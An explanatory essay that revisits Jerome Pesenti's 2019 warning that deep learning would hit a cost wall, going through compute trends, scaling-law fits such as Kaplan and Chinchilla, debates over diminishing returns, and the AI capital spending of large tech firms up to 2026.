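# Jerome Pesenti's 2019 warning that deep learning would hit a wall, and the debate over whether scaling suffices

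## What did Pesenti say, and what did he mean by a wall?

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, a very large number of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which output it gives for which input. To train a network, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones (the loss), and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. They repeat this many millions of times. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, learns in this way to predict the next token of a text, which is roughly a word or part of one.

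The amount of calculation needed to train a network is called compute. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Doubling a network's parameters roughly doubles the compute needed for each example, and doubling the number of examples doubles the total again. A model ten times larger that learns from ten times more data therefore takes about a hundred times more compute to train. Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. Scaling means increasing parameters, data and compute in the expectation that the model will get better, and models kept getting better through the 2010s.

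In 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook (now Meta), warned that this growth could not continue at that pace and that the field was going to "hit the wall". He meant several things by that phrase, and some have held up better than others.

### Pesenti and Facebook's AI division

Facebook hired Pesenti in January 2018 and created the post of vice president of AI for him. He had co-founded Vivisimo, a search company that IBM bought, and had led the development of IBM's Watson platform, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. Between IBM and Facebook, he was co-chief executive of BenevolentAI, which uses AI to look for new drugs. At Facebook he took charge of two groups, according to Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook’s head of AI research*: the research lab FAIR, which the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun had founded in 2013, and the Applied Machine Learning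 group, which put AI into Facebook's products. LeCun stayed on as chief AI scientist.

The division's work ranged from basic research to ranking posts and advertisements. In *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, Kahn (2020) asked Pesenti what FAIR had done for the business. Pesenti named PyTorch (software that Facebook gave away and used to write most of its own neural networks), a system for recognising objects in images, automatic translation, and RoBERTa, a language model that helped to find hate speech and bullying. Facebook said its AI models made more than 200 trillion predictions and over 6 billion translations a day.

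Pesenti gave the warning as a manager with a very large computing bill, not as a sceptic who thought deep learning was a fad. Most of that bill had nothing to do with experiments. Each new post on Facebook set hundreds of algorithms running in parallel, and inference was still the most expensive thing the company did with machine learning, as Pesenti told the investor Matt Turck in the spring of 2020. But the cost of training had jumped, and single runs of the most advanced systems had begun to cost millions of dollars.

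### The talk in July and the interview in December

Pesenti first made the argument in public at a conference in San Francisco in July 2019. He told the audience that the growing need for compute was keeping him up at night because companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) also reports that he cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. He said nobody could keep pace with that. Progress would continue, but more slowly, and engineers would have to get more out of the hardware and software they had. But he also told the conference, "We still see gains with increase of compute."

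VentureBeat cited Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University presented that same day, as an example of a system that needed little computing power. It could take on world-class players, and its training cost about $150 in cloud computing.

Pesenti's remark about the wall comes from a December 2019 interview with *Wired*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* and Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* both include the passage. He said the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. An experiment might cost seven figures at the time, but costs would not reach nine or ten figures, because "nobody can afford that". The field would therefore hit the wall at some point, he said, and in many ways it already had. He acknowledged that some areas had not reached the limit of scaling, but in most, researchers now had to weigh costs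 against benefits and think about how to get the most from the compute they had.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Seven figures means between one and ten million dollars; nine figures start at a hundred million and ten at a billion. At tenfold a year, a seven-figure experiment of 2019 becomes a nine-figure one in 2021 and a ten-figure one in 2022. His own premise led, within three years, to a sum he thought impossible, so either the growth would stop or the sum would turn out to be possible after all. (Budgets of that size did come: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the AI company Anthropic alone, although that buys far more than one experiment.)

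In the same interview, Pesenti made a different kind of complaint. Becker's Hospital Review quotes him as saying that "if you are really honest", deep learning had many limitations. He said it could pick up human biases, was hard to explain, and lacked common sense, and that it was closer to pattern matching than to a robust understanding of meaning. Mic reports that he also said people could apply it to mathematics, proteins, and much else.

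### The estimate he was answering

The figure of ten times a year came from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), a short analysis of how much compute went into training AI systems. OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. The analysis excluded the compute used to run the systems after training. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations.

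OpenAI counted the operations directly where it could, multiplying the work per training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise it estimated them from the number of chips and the days they ran, assuming that the chips worked at about a third of their rated speed. The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network with which the series begins. It was trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, which gives an estimate of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while the direct count gives 0.0054. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program of 2017, compute grew by a factor of 300,000, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing a little over tenfold a year. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, as the quotation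 in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* shows.) Compute would have grown sevenfold in the same period under Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years.

It matters for Pesenti's argument that OpenAI based this estimate on systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so its line follows the upper edge of the field and not the typical project. The estimate's appendix also lists important results that took very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than the system on the chart that used the most.

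OpenAI also counted operations, not dollars. Part of the growth came from chips that did more work for the same price, so cost rose more slowly than compute. In July Pesenti said that compute was going up tenfold a year, which matched OpenAI's finding. By December he was saying that cost was going up tenfold a year, which OpenAI had not found. This mistake makes the wall seem closer than OpenAI's data suggested.

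OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. It agreed that cost would eventually limit how many chips anyone could run together and that physics would limit the chips themselves. But it thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". It added that companies used most of their compute for inference and could turn some of those machines over to training. Pesenti knew about the demand for inference too, since his own machines were busy with it. But he was considering what a company would approve for one experiment in 2019, while OpenAI was considering what the world could pay if the incentive were strong enough.

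Pesenti was soon proved right about the pace itself. A forum post titled *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend predicted about ten doublings. Growth then continued at a lower but still very high rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

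### Four claims in one warning

Pesenti soon played the warning down. In a spring 2020 interview, which Turck published as a transcript in *Facebook as an AI company*, Pesenti explained that he was "just stating the obvious", because growth of ten times a year cannot last forever. He also said that scale works, and that this had surprised many experts, himself included. He was still pushing his team to find the next advance from scaling up. One of the team's products was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9 billion parameters, which was the largest chat model available at the time but small by the standards of a few years later.

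That is a milder position than the one in the press accounts. To say that exponential growth ends somewhere is to say nothing about when, whereas in December he had named a price that nobody could pay and had said that in many ways the wall was already there. It is fairer to take the statements of 2019 as they stood, and to pull them apart:

1. The compute that goes into the largest experiments cannot keep growing tenfold a year.
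2. The most that any company can afford for one experiment is near.
3. From then on, progress will depend on using compute more efficiently.
4. Deep learning, as it stood, lacked common sense.

The claim about growth was almost certainly true. If the cost of a million-dollar experiment grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 trillion after eight years, roughly the world's annual economic output.

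Pesenti's only risky claim was the one about affordability. "Nobody can afford that" could mean that nobody has the money or that nobody expects to earn it back. The second is the more natural reading, because Facebook and Google were so rich in 2019. On that reading, the ceiling rises as soon as people expect more from a larger model.

If Pesenti meant that efficiency would have to replace growth, his point about efficiency follows from the claim about affordability. If he meant only that more efficiency would be useful, the point is true whatever happens to budgets, since a company that learns to train the same model for half the money can also spend the original amount on a larger one.

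AI's lack of common sense is a separate problem from the cost of scaling. If more scale did not solve it, even a company with unlimited money would face it. Pesenti never said that more scale could not solve it. He was describing the systems that existed then, including BlenderBot, and he told Turck that human-level intelligence would not arrive within the next decade.

### A rebuttal, and Pesenti after Meta

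Analytics India Magazine replied with *Facebook’s AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall*, which argued that researchers always find a way around a roadblock. It cited Google's advances in quantum computing, open-source software that lets companies share the cost of research, and new AI processors from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel. The argument about processors was sound, since cheaper calculation delays the point at which experiments become unaffordable. Quantum computing was a weak example, because Google had shown its machine's advantage on a calculation with no bearing on neural networks. The article also got Pesenti's figures wrong. He had said that no company could afford a nine- or ten-figure experiment, but the article reported him as warning that eight or nine figures of research spending might be too much for many companies. It left out the best reply available, which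 OpenAI had already made in 2018, that companies with enough to gain might decide to pay.

Pesenti left Meta in 2022 and later founded Sizzle, a company that makes an AI tutor. In December 2022 he discussed large models in *Jerome Pesenti*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. He did not mention his 2019 warning, but he covered everything in it. He said that scale was "working amazingly well" and that a year earlier he would not have guessed the field could come so far. Just before he left, Meta had switched on one of the world's largest computing clusters, at a cost he would not disclose but called staggering. The expense worried him, but he did not see how anyone could avoid it when the method worked so well. He still thought the field was wasteful and still expected gains from efficiency. He estimated that AI had come one per cent of the way to human intelligence.

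By 2022 Pesenti's view of efficiency hadn't changed, and he still thought the systems understood little. But his employer had paid for scaling, and he no longer talked as if the cost were impossible to meet.

### Four kinds of wall, and two senses of "scaling suffices"

People who argue about a wall in AI often mean different limits, and it is easy to mistake evidence against one for evidence against all. A cost limit means that nobody can or will pay for the next step up in scale. An input limit means that the money is available, but the training text, chips or electricity it would buy is not. A returns limit means that a company builds a larger model and finds it only slightly better. A method limit means that some ability stays out of reach of this kind of system at any size.

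Pesenti's wall was a limit of cost. His talk of weighing costs against benefits hints at a limit of returns, and his remark about common sense could begin an argument for a limit of method, but he made neither argument. Some readers, however, went further. Mic, for example, concluded from his statement about the price of experiments that AI "may be reaching its ceiling".

Later critics have explicitly described the other kinds of limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sees a limit on returns. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. LeCun, who has since left Meta, sees a limit in the method itself and calls language models "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence" (quoted in Small, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’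 and ‘Inexperienced’*, 2026). Spending, however large, is not by itself evidence against that claim.

The opposite view, that scaling suffices, is just as ambiguous. It can mean narrowly that larger versions of the same models are enough, or broadly that current methods are enough together with the ordinary improvements that laboratories make every year. Suppose a language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but becomes good at mathematics only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and is adjusted according to its scores. Suppose it also needs a lot of inference compute to reason before it answers. Then the narrow claim is false for mathematics, but the broad one may still be true. The broad claim is more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can call almost any advance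 an ordinary improvement once it has happened.

Both senses also leave open what scaling is supposed to suffice for. The usual answer is human-level or "general" intelligence, a term Pesenti disliked. He argued that human intelligence is fitted to survival in one particular world and so is not general. He told Kahn he preferred to talk about goals such as software that can transfer a skill from one task to another or learn from less data.

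## Does each increase in scale buy less than the one before?

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by less than the tenfold increase before it. This follows from the same formulas that gave OpenAI and others the confidence to scale. But customers pay for results such as a working program or a correct translation, and a small fall in loss can improve those a lot or hardly at all. Pesenti hinted at a limit of returns when he talked of weighing costs against benefits. That limit could be real for the loss but still some way off for the results customers want.

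### How researchers measured the returns

Two years before Pesenti's warning, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, made an early broad measurement of how much a network improves with more training examples. For *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, they took strong existing networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and cut each training set into portions. Each portion was about twice the size of the last, and the largest was at least a hundred times the smallest. For each one, they searched for the best network size, trained a network of that size, and scored it on examples it had never seen. The work took about fifty years of computing time on graphics chips.

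In all four fields the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same fraction. In translation the exponent was −0.128, so each doubling cut the error by between 8 and 9 per cent. The measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas earlier theory had suggested −0.5 or −1, at which four times the data would at least halve the error. At −0.35, halving the error takes about seven times the data, and at −0.07 about twenty thousand times. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent. A better design therefore had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount, and returns kept falling at the same rate.

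Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI then studied language models in much more detail in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of text a network could take in at once, and the number of examples in each training step. Performance depended heavily on parameters, data and compute, and only slightly on depth and width.

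They measured the usual loss for language models. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction.

The team fitted one formula for each of the three factors, for cases where the other two were not holding the model back. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The formula for compute is

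L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the team divided the text into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. To cut the loss by 10 per cent takes (1/0.9)^20 times the compute, which is about 8 times. To halve it takes 2^20 times, about a million.

Suppose a laboratory starts with a loss of 3 and multiplies its compute by ten, three times over. The loss falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Each step cuts the loss by 11 per cent, so the results form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and it is fair to call the progress steady. But the absolute reductions shrink, from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, while each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Per unit of compute, the third step reduces the loss by about one-eleventh as much as the second.

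Kaplan and colleagues wrote that because their scaling laws are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also concludes from their exponents that each doubling of the model or the data lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

### A floor under the loss

A formula like this can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and nobody can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan's team knew this and had also found a second problem. Their results suggested using most new compute for larger models and only a little for more data. At some scale, the compute formula would therefore give a lower loss than the data formula gave for so little data. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down at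 or before that point.

The advice about data turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data, and they did it by three methods:

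- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget the loss traced a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to all the results.

All three methods pointed to growing the model and the data at roughly equal rates. With ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of about 3.2, whereas Kaplan's results implied factors of 5.5 for the model and 1.8 for the data.

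Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Engineers usually shrink it on a schedule so that the network settles towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models. A loss measured partway through such a run is too high because the adjustments are still large, and this distorted the comparison between short and long training. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small. If data grows as fast as Hoffmann's team recommends, the contradiction in Kaplan's formulas nearly disappears, because the lowest loss achievable with that data then falls with an exponent of about 0.048, close to the 0.050 for compute.

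The team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over seven points more than Gopher. That was a record in 2022, but later models have scored much higher.

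The third method gave the formula that people now usually mean by a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

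For Chinchilla, the formula adds 0.083 for model size and 0.163 for data to a constant 1.69, giving a loss of 1.94. For Gopher it gives 1.99. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between model size and data, Chinchilla's loss would have been 1.86. Dividing Gopher's compute better therefore reduced the loss by more than half as much as a further tenfold increase in compute would have.

Hoffmann's team also got some of the constants wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the team's results from a chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the colour. The published formula did not fit these points, partly because the exponent for data had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to spoil the predictions. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed.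 Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The old formula favoured about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained with 20. The corrected formula favours about 20, in line with the other two methods.

The table starts from Chinchilla and applies both sets of constants to larger models, with the extra compute always divided evenly.

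| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The gains shrink faster here than in Kaplan's formula, because the floor makes up a growing share of the remaining loss. Under Kaplan's exponent, cutting the loss by 10 per cent takes about 8 times the compute. Under the 2022 constants, the same cut takes about 30,000 times the compute, starting from Chinchilla. Under the re-fit, it is impossible at any scale because it would take the loss below the floor, though this isn't certain, since the floor has a standard error of 0.03. Kaplan's team fitted its formula to smaller models with higher losses, where the floor matters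 less.

Increasing only model size or only training data works even less well than increasing both. Under the 2022 constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks numbers like these are much less impressive than their reputation. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed grew that fast. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each took about 70 times the compute of the one before, and people would expect a noticeable difference from putting 70 times the resources into anything else too.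 Ord grants that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result every year, but they lower the whole curve without changing its shape, much as Baidu's team had found.

The arithmetic is right, but the twentieth power comes from measuring accuracy as one divided by the loss. This treats the whole loss as inaccuracy, including the part that no model could remove. Only the loss above that floor is avoidable, and by the 2022 constants, halving Chinchilla's avoidable loss would take about 100 times its compute. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the millionfold increase that the twentieth power implies for halving the whole loss.

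Kaplan and colleagues had a good argument for counting this way. If a string of random tokens were added to every text, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount even though the models were exactly as good as before. Only the distance from the floor matters, and even a small reduction in it might make a model noticeably better.

Ord explains the paradox without concluding that scaling was a mistake. He says that companies had plenty of room to spend more, and that the benefits might grow much faster than the technical measures do. For example, a system that could do half of the world's work would justify enormous spending.

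Ord is less impressed by the evidence that more compute brings more revenue. OpenAI has published charts in which both roughly triple each year, and the company argues that compute leads to better models and so to more revenue. Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, record Ord's reply to a reader who cited this evidence. He wrote that revenue would have to rise in direct proportion to compute, even though the loss falls only with an exponent of 0.05, and he thought it more likely that revenue was paying for the compute. He is right that the charts don't show which causes the other, but his comparison with the loss assumes that the loss is a fair guide to what a model is worth.

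### Why loss is not ability

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, many of which are easy to predict. A model that gets one digit wrong in a long calculation can have almost the same loss as a model that gets it right, but its answer is useless. This problem matters more as tasks get longer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this out for a task of many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of getting through t steps is p^t. The length it completes half the time is the t at which p^t = 0.5, so

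t = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake fails the task, it has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 7 steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like almost no progress on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

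This matters, but it doesn't show that more compute is good value. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a task ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate. The benefit of more compute therefore depends on how fast the error rate falls as compute grows. If it fell as slowly as the loss in Kaplan's scaling law, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 12 per cent. For length to grow in proportion to compute, each tenfold increase in compute would have to cut the error rate by 90 per cent.

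The team also gave seven open models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The models came from two families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The team then named one word at a time, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, without reasoning before it answered. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. The larger models stayed accurate for more steps, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although the team tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

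Even the best of the seven models fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent on each turn, it would have lasted 69, so errors must have become more common as the task went on. The team replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, and the models made more mistakes when more of those answers were wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters had little trouble with a long record if it was correct, but wrong answers in it still led them to make mistakes. Scale therefore helped a great deal with length but did not solve the problem of earlier errors leading to more errors at all. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

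Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. A programmer can often find and fix a mistake, and a model that adds numbers reliably may still fail at real work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured real software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained METR's early results well. He notes that if the chance is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as the ones it completes half the time.

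Later work undermined the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves and found that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, and Ord accepted the correction. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such curves can't show whether the rate falls within a task either, because they mix different tasks. Suppose an agent fails quickly at half of its tasks and hardly ever at the rest. After a while only the easy tasks are still running, so the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. The step formula is therefore useful for explaining why small improvements can matter, but not for predicting how long a real task a model will finish.

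In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a smooth rise in accuracy on single tokens can look like a sudden jump in the score. A model with a 50 per cent chance of getting each token right scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent it scores 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent.

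That removes much of the mystery but not the practical importance, because someone who needs the whole answer can't use one with only seven of ten tokens correct. A smooth decline in loss also doesn't show in advance which tasks will become possible. Kaplan and colleagues had compared it to economic growth, which can look smooth in total without showing which inventions produced it.

### Scores with a ceiling

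Published test scores measure ability more directly than the loss does, and they often show diminishing returns too. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, reports projections for AI-written computer programs in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts the share that work from about 65 to about 75 per cent. A billion-dollar model would reach about 80 per cent, and halving the remaining failures, to reach 90 per cent, would take a trillion-dollar model. But when CSET wrote, the record was already higher than all of these figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

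Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, makes a similar case with MMLU-Pro, a newer version of MMLU. He concludes that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points, and that there may be an intrinsic limit to scaling alone. He still expects progress from better training methods and from letting models think for longer, so his argument counts only against the narrow claim that larger versions of the same models are enough.

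Even for the narrow claim, the evidence is weak. Shukla got his figure by drawing an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and measuring how steeply it rises. He did not compare a series of models that differed only in scale. His curve levels off near 95 per cent, so it will show small gains there regardless of how the models perform. He reports that other types of curve gave much the same result, but the ones he names also level off. The narrow margin of error on his rate of decline shows only that one smooth curve fits another.

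He also misapplies the scaling law. He uses the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula for compute, but it belongs to parameters. If compute is divided evenly between parameters and data, parameters grow as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute should be about half as large. The one or two points are not a stable rate even by his own figures, since elsewhere he gives about 12 points, then 3, then less than 1 for successive tenfold increases.

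The 100 per cent ceiling on test scores would make progress hard to measure even with a better curve. A model that scores 90 per cent has only 10 points left to gain, however good its successor is. On Shukla's own figures, 5.6 times the compute takes a model from 90 to 95 per cent. That five-point gain halves the remaining mistakes and, by the step formula, would double the length of the tasks the model can complete. A score that flattens near the top of a test could therefore reflect either a real slowdown or continued rapid improvement. To tell which, researchers need tests that the best models still mostly fail.

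## Could firms pay for more scaling, and find the data, chips and power?

As Pesenti predicted, compute could not keep growing tenfold a year, and its growth slowed to four to five times a year. But he was wrong that companies were close to the most they could afford for one experiment. The largest training runs now cost more than the sum he said nobody could pay, and the companies behind them spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new machines. Scaling also requires training text, memory chips and power lines, which money doesn't create. By late 2026, the biggest spenders were also spending more than their businesses brought in.

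### When the money was supposed to run out

A year before Pesenti's talk, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long companies and the US government could afford to sustain OpenAI's compute trend. A dollar bought ten times more compute every 4 to 12 years, so even with falling prices, the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research in a year, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1 per cent of national output, a share that the Manhattan Project had reached. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6.

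Carey's limit on what a company could spend was 200 times the $100 million that Pesenti thought out of reach. The trend is so steep that costs would rise from Pesenti's figure to Carey's in only about three years.

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise for CSET with later figures. At Google's advertised prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. If the old trend had continued, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. The cost would have matched the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and passed US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, it would still have passed US GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later. The supply of chips was an even earlier limit, because by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

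Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years if it hadn't already. It had already broken by then. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, staying on trend would have required an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 to $1.5 billion, and nobody had run one.

Both calculations were sound, but they could show only that the rate had to fall, not how far. Lohn and Musser expected companies to rely more on efficiency and on specific applications. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as had been spent on finding the Higgs boson.

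### What happened to compute and cost

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times as much compute in five years, or growth of 4.2 to 4.4 times a year depending on the dates used. If compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased 100,000 times, and the largest model of 2025 would have used about 60 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth, based on many models, has a likely range of four to six.

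Less public information is available after that. Companies do not publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says its data on such models is limited from early 2025 onwards. It estimates that the total computing power available to OpenAI grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. That total includes the machines that answer customers' questions, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

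Training costs have risen more slowly than compute. A 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that they were growing 2.4 times a year and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. These figures include hardware costs only in proportion to the share of the machines' working life used for training. Epoch AI's newer *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. This is consistent with its other figures, since if compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more of it each year, cost should grow about 3.4 times a year.

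So nine-figure experiments, which Pesenti had ruled out, were normal for the leading companies by 2025. If costs kept rising at that rate, a ten-figure experiment would follow in 2026, but this is an extrapolation, not a reported price.

### The spending of the largest firms

Individual training runs are a small part of what companies now pay for AI. Most of the money is capital spending on data centres and the equipment in them. Capital spending by the largest data-centre operators, often called hyperscalers, rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Four of them plan to spend a combined $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance added up in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

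The table combines his figures for the year with third-quarter results from Meta (2026), Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
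|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Meta, Pesenti's old employer, spent more than half its revenue this way, or about $380 million a day. At that rate, it spent the price of the experiment he had called impossible in a little over six hours. The comparison is loose, because the money buys equipment that serves thousands of experiments as well as Meta's ordinary business. Even so, Pesenti could hardly have expected in 2019 that his company would approve that budget.

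### Revenue and borrowed money

Revenue from customers let AI companies afford more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales multiplied up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and now spends more than 20 times that in a quarter.

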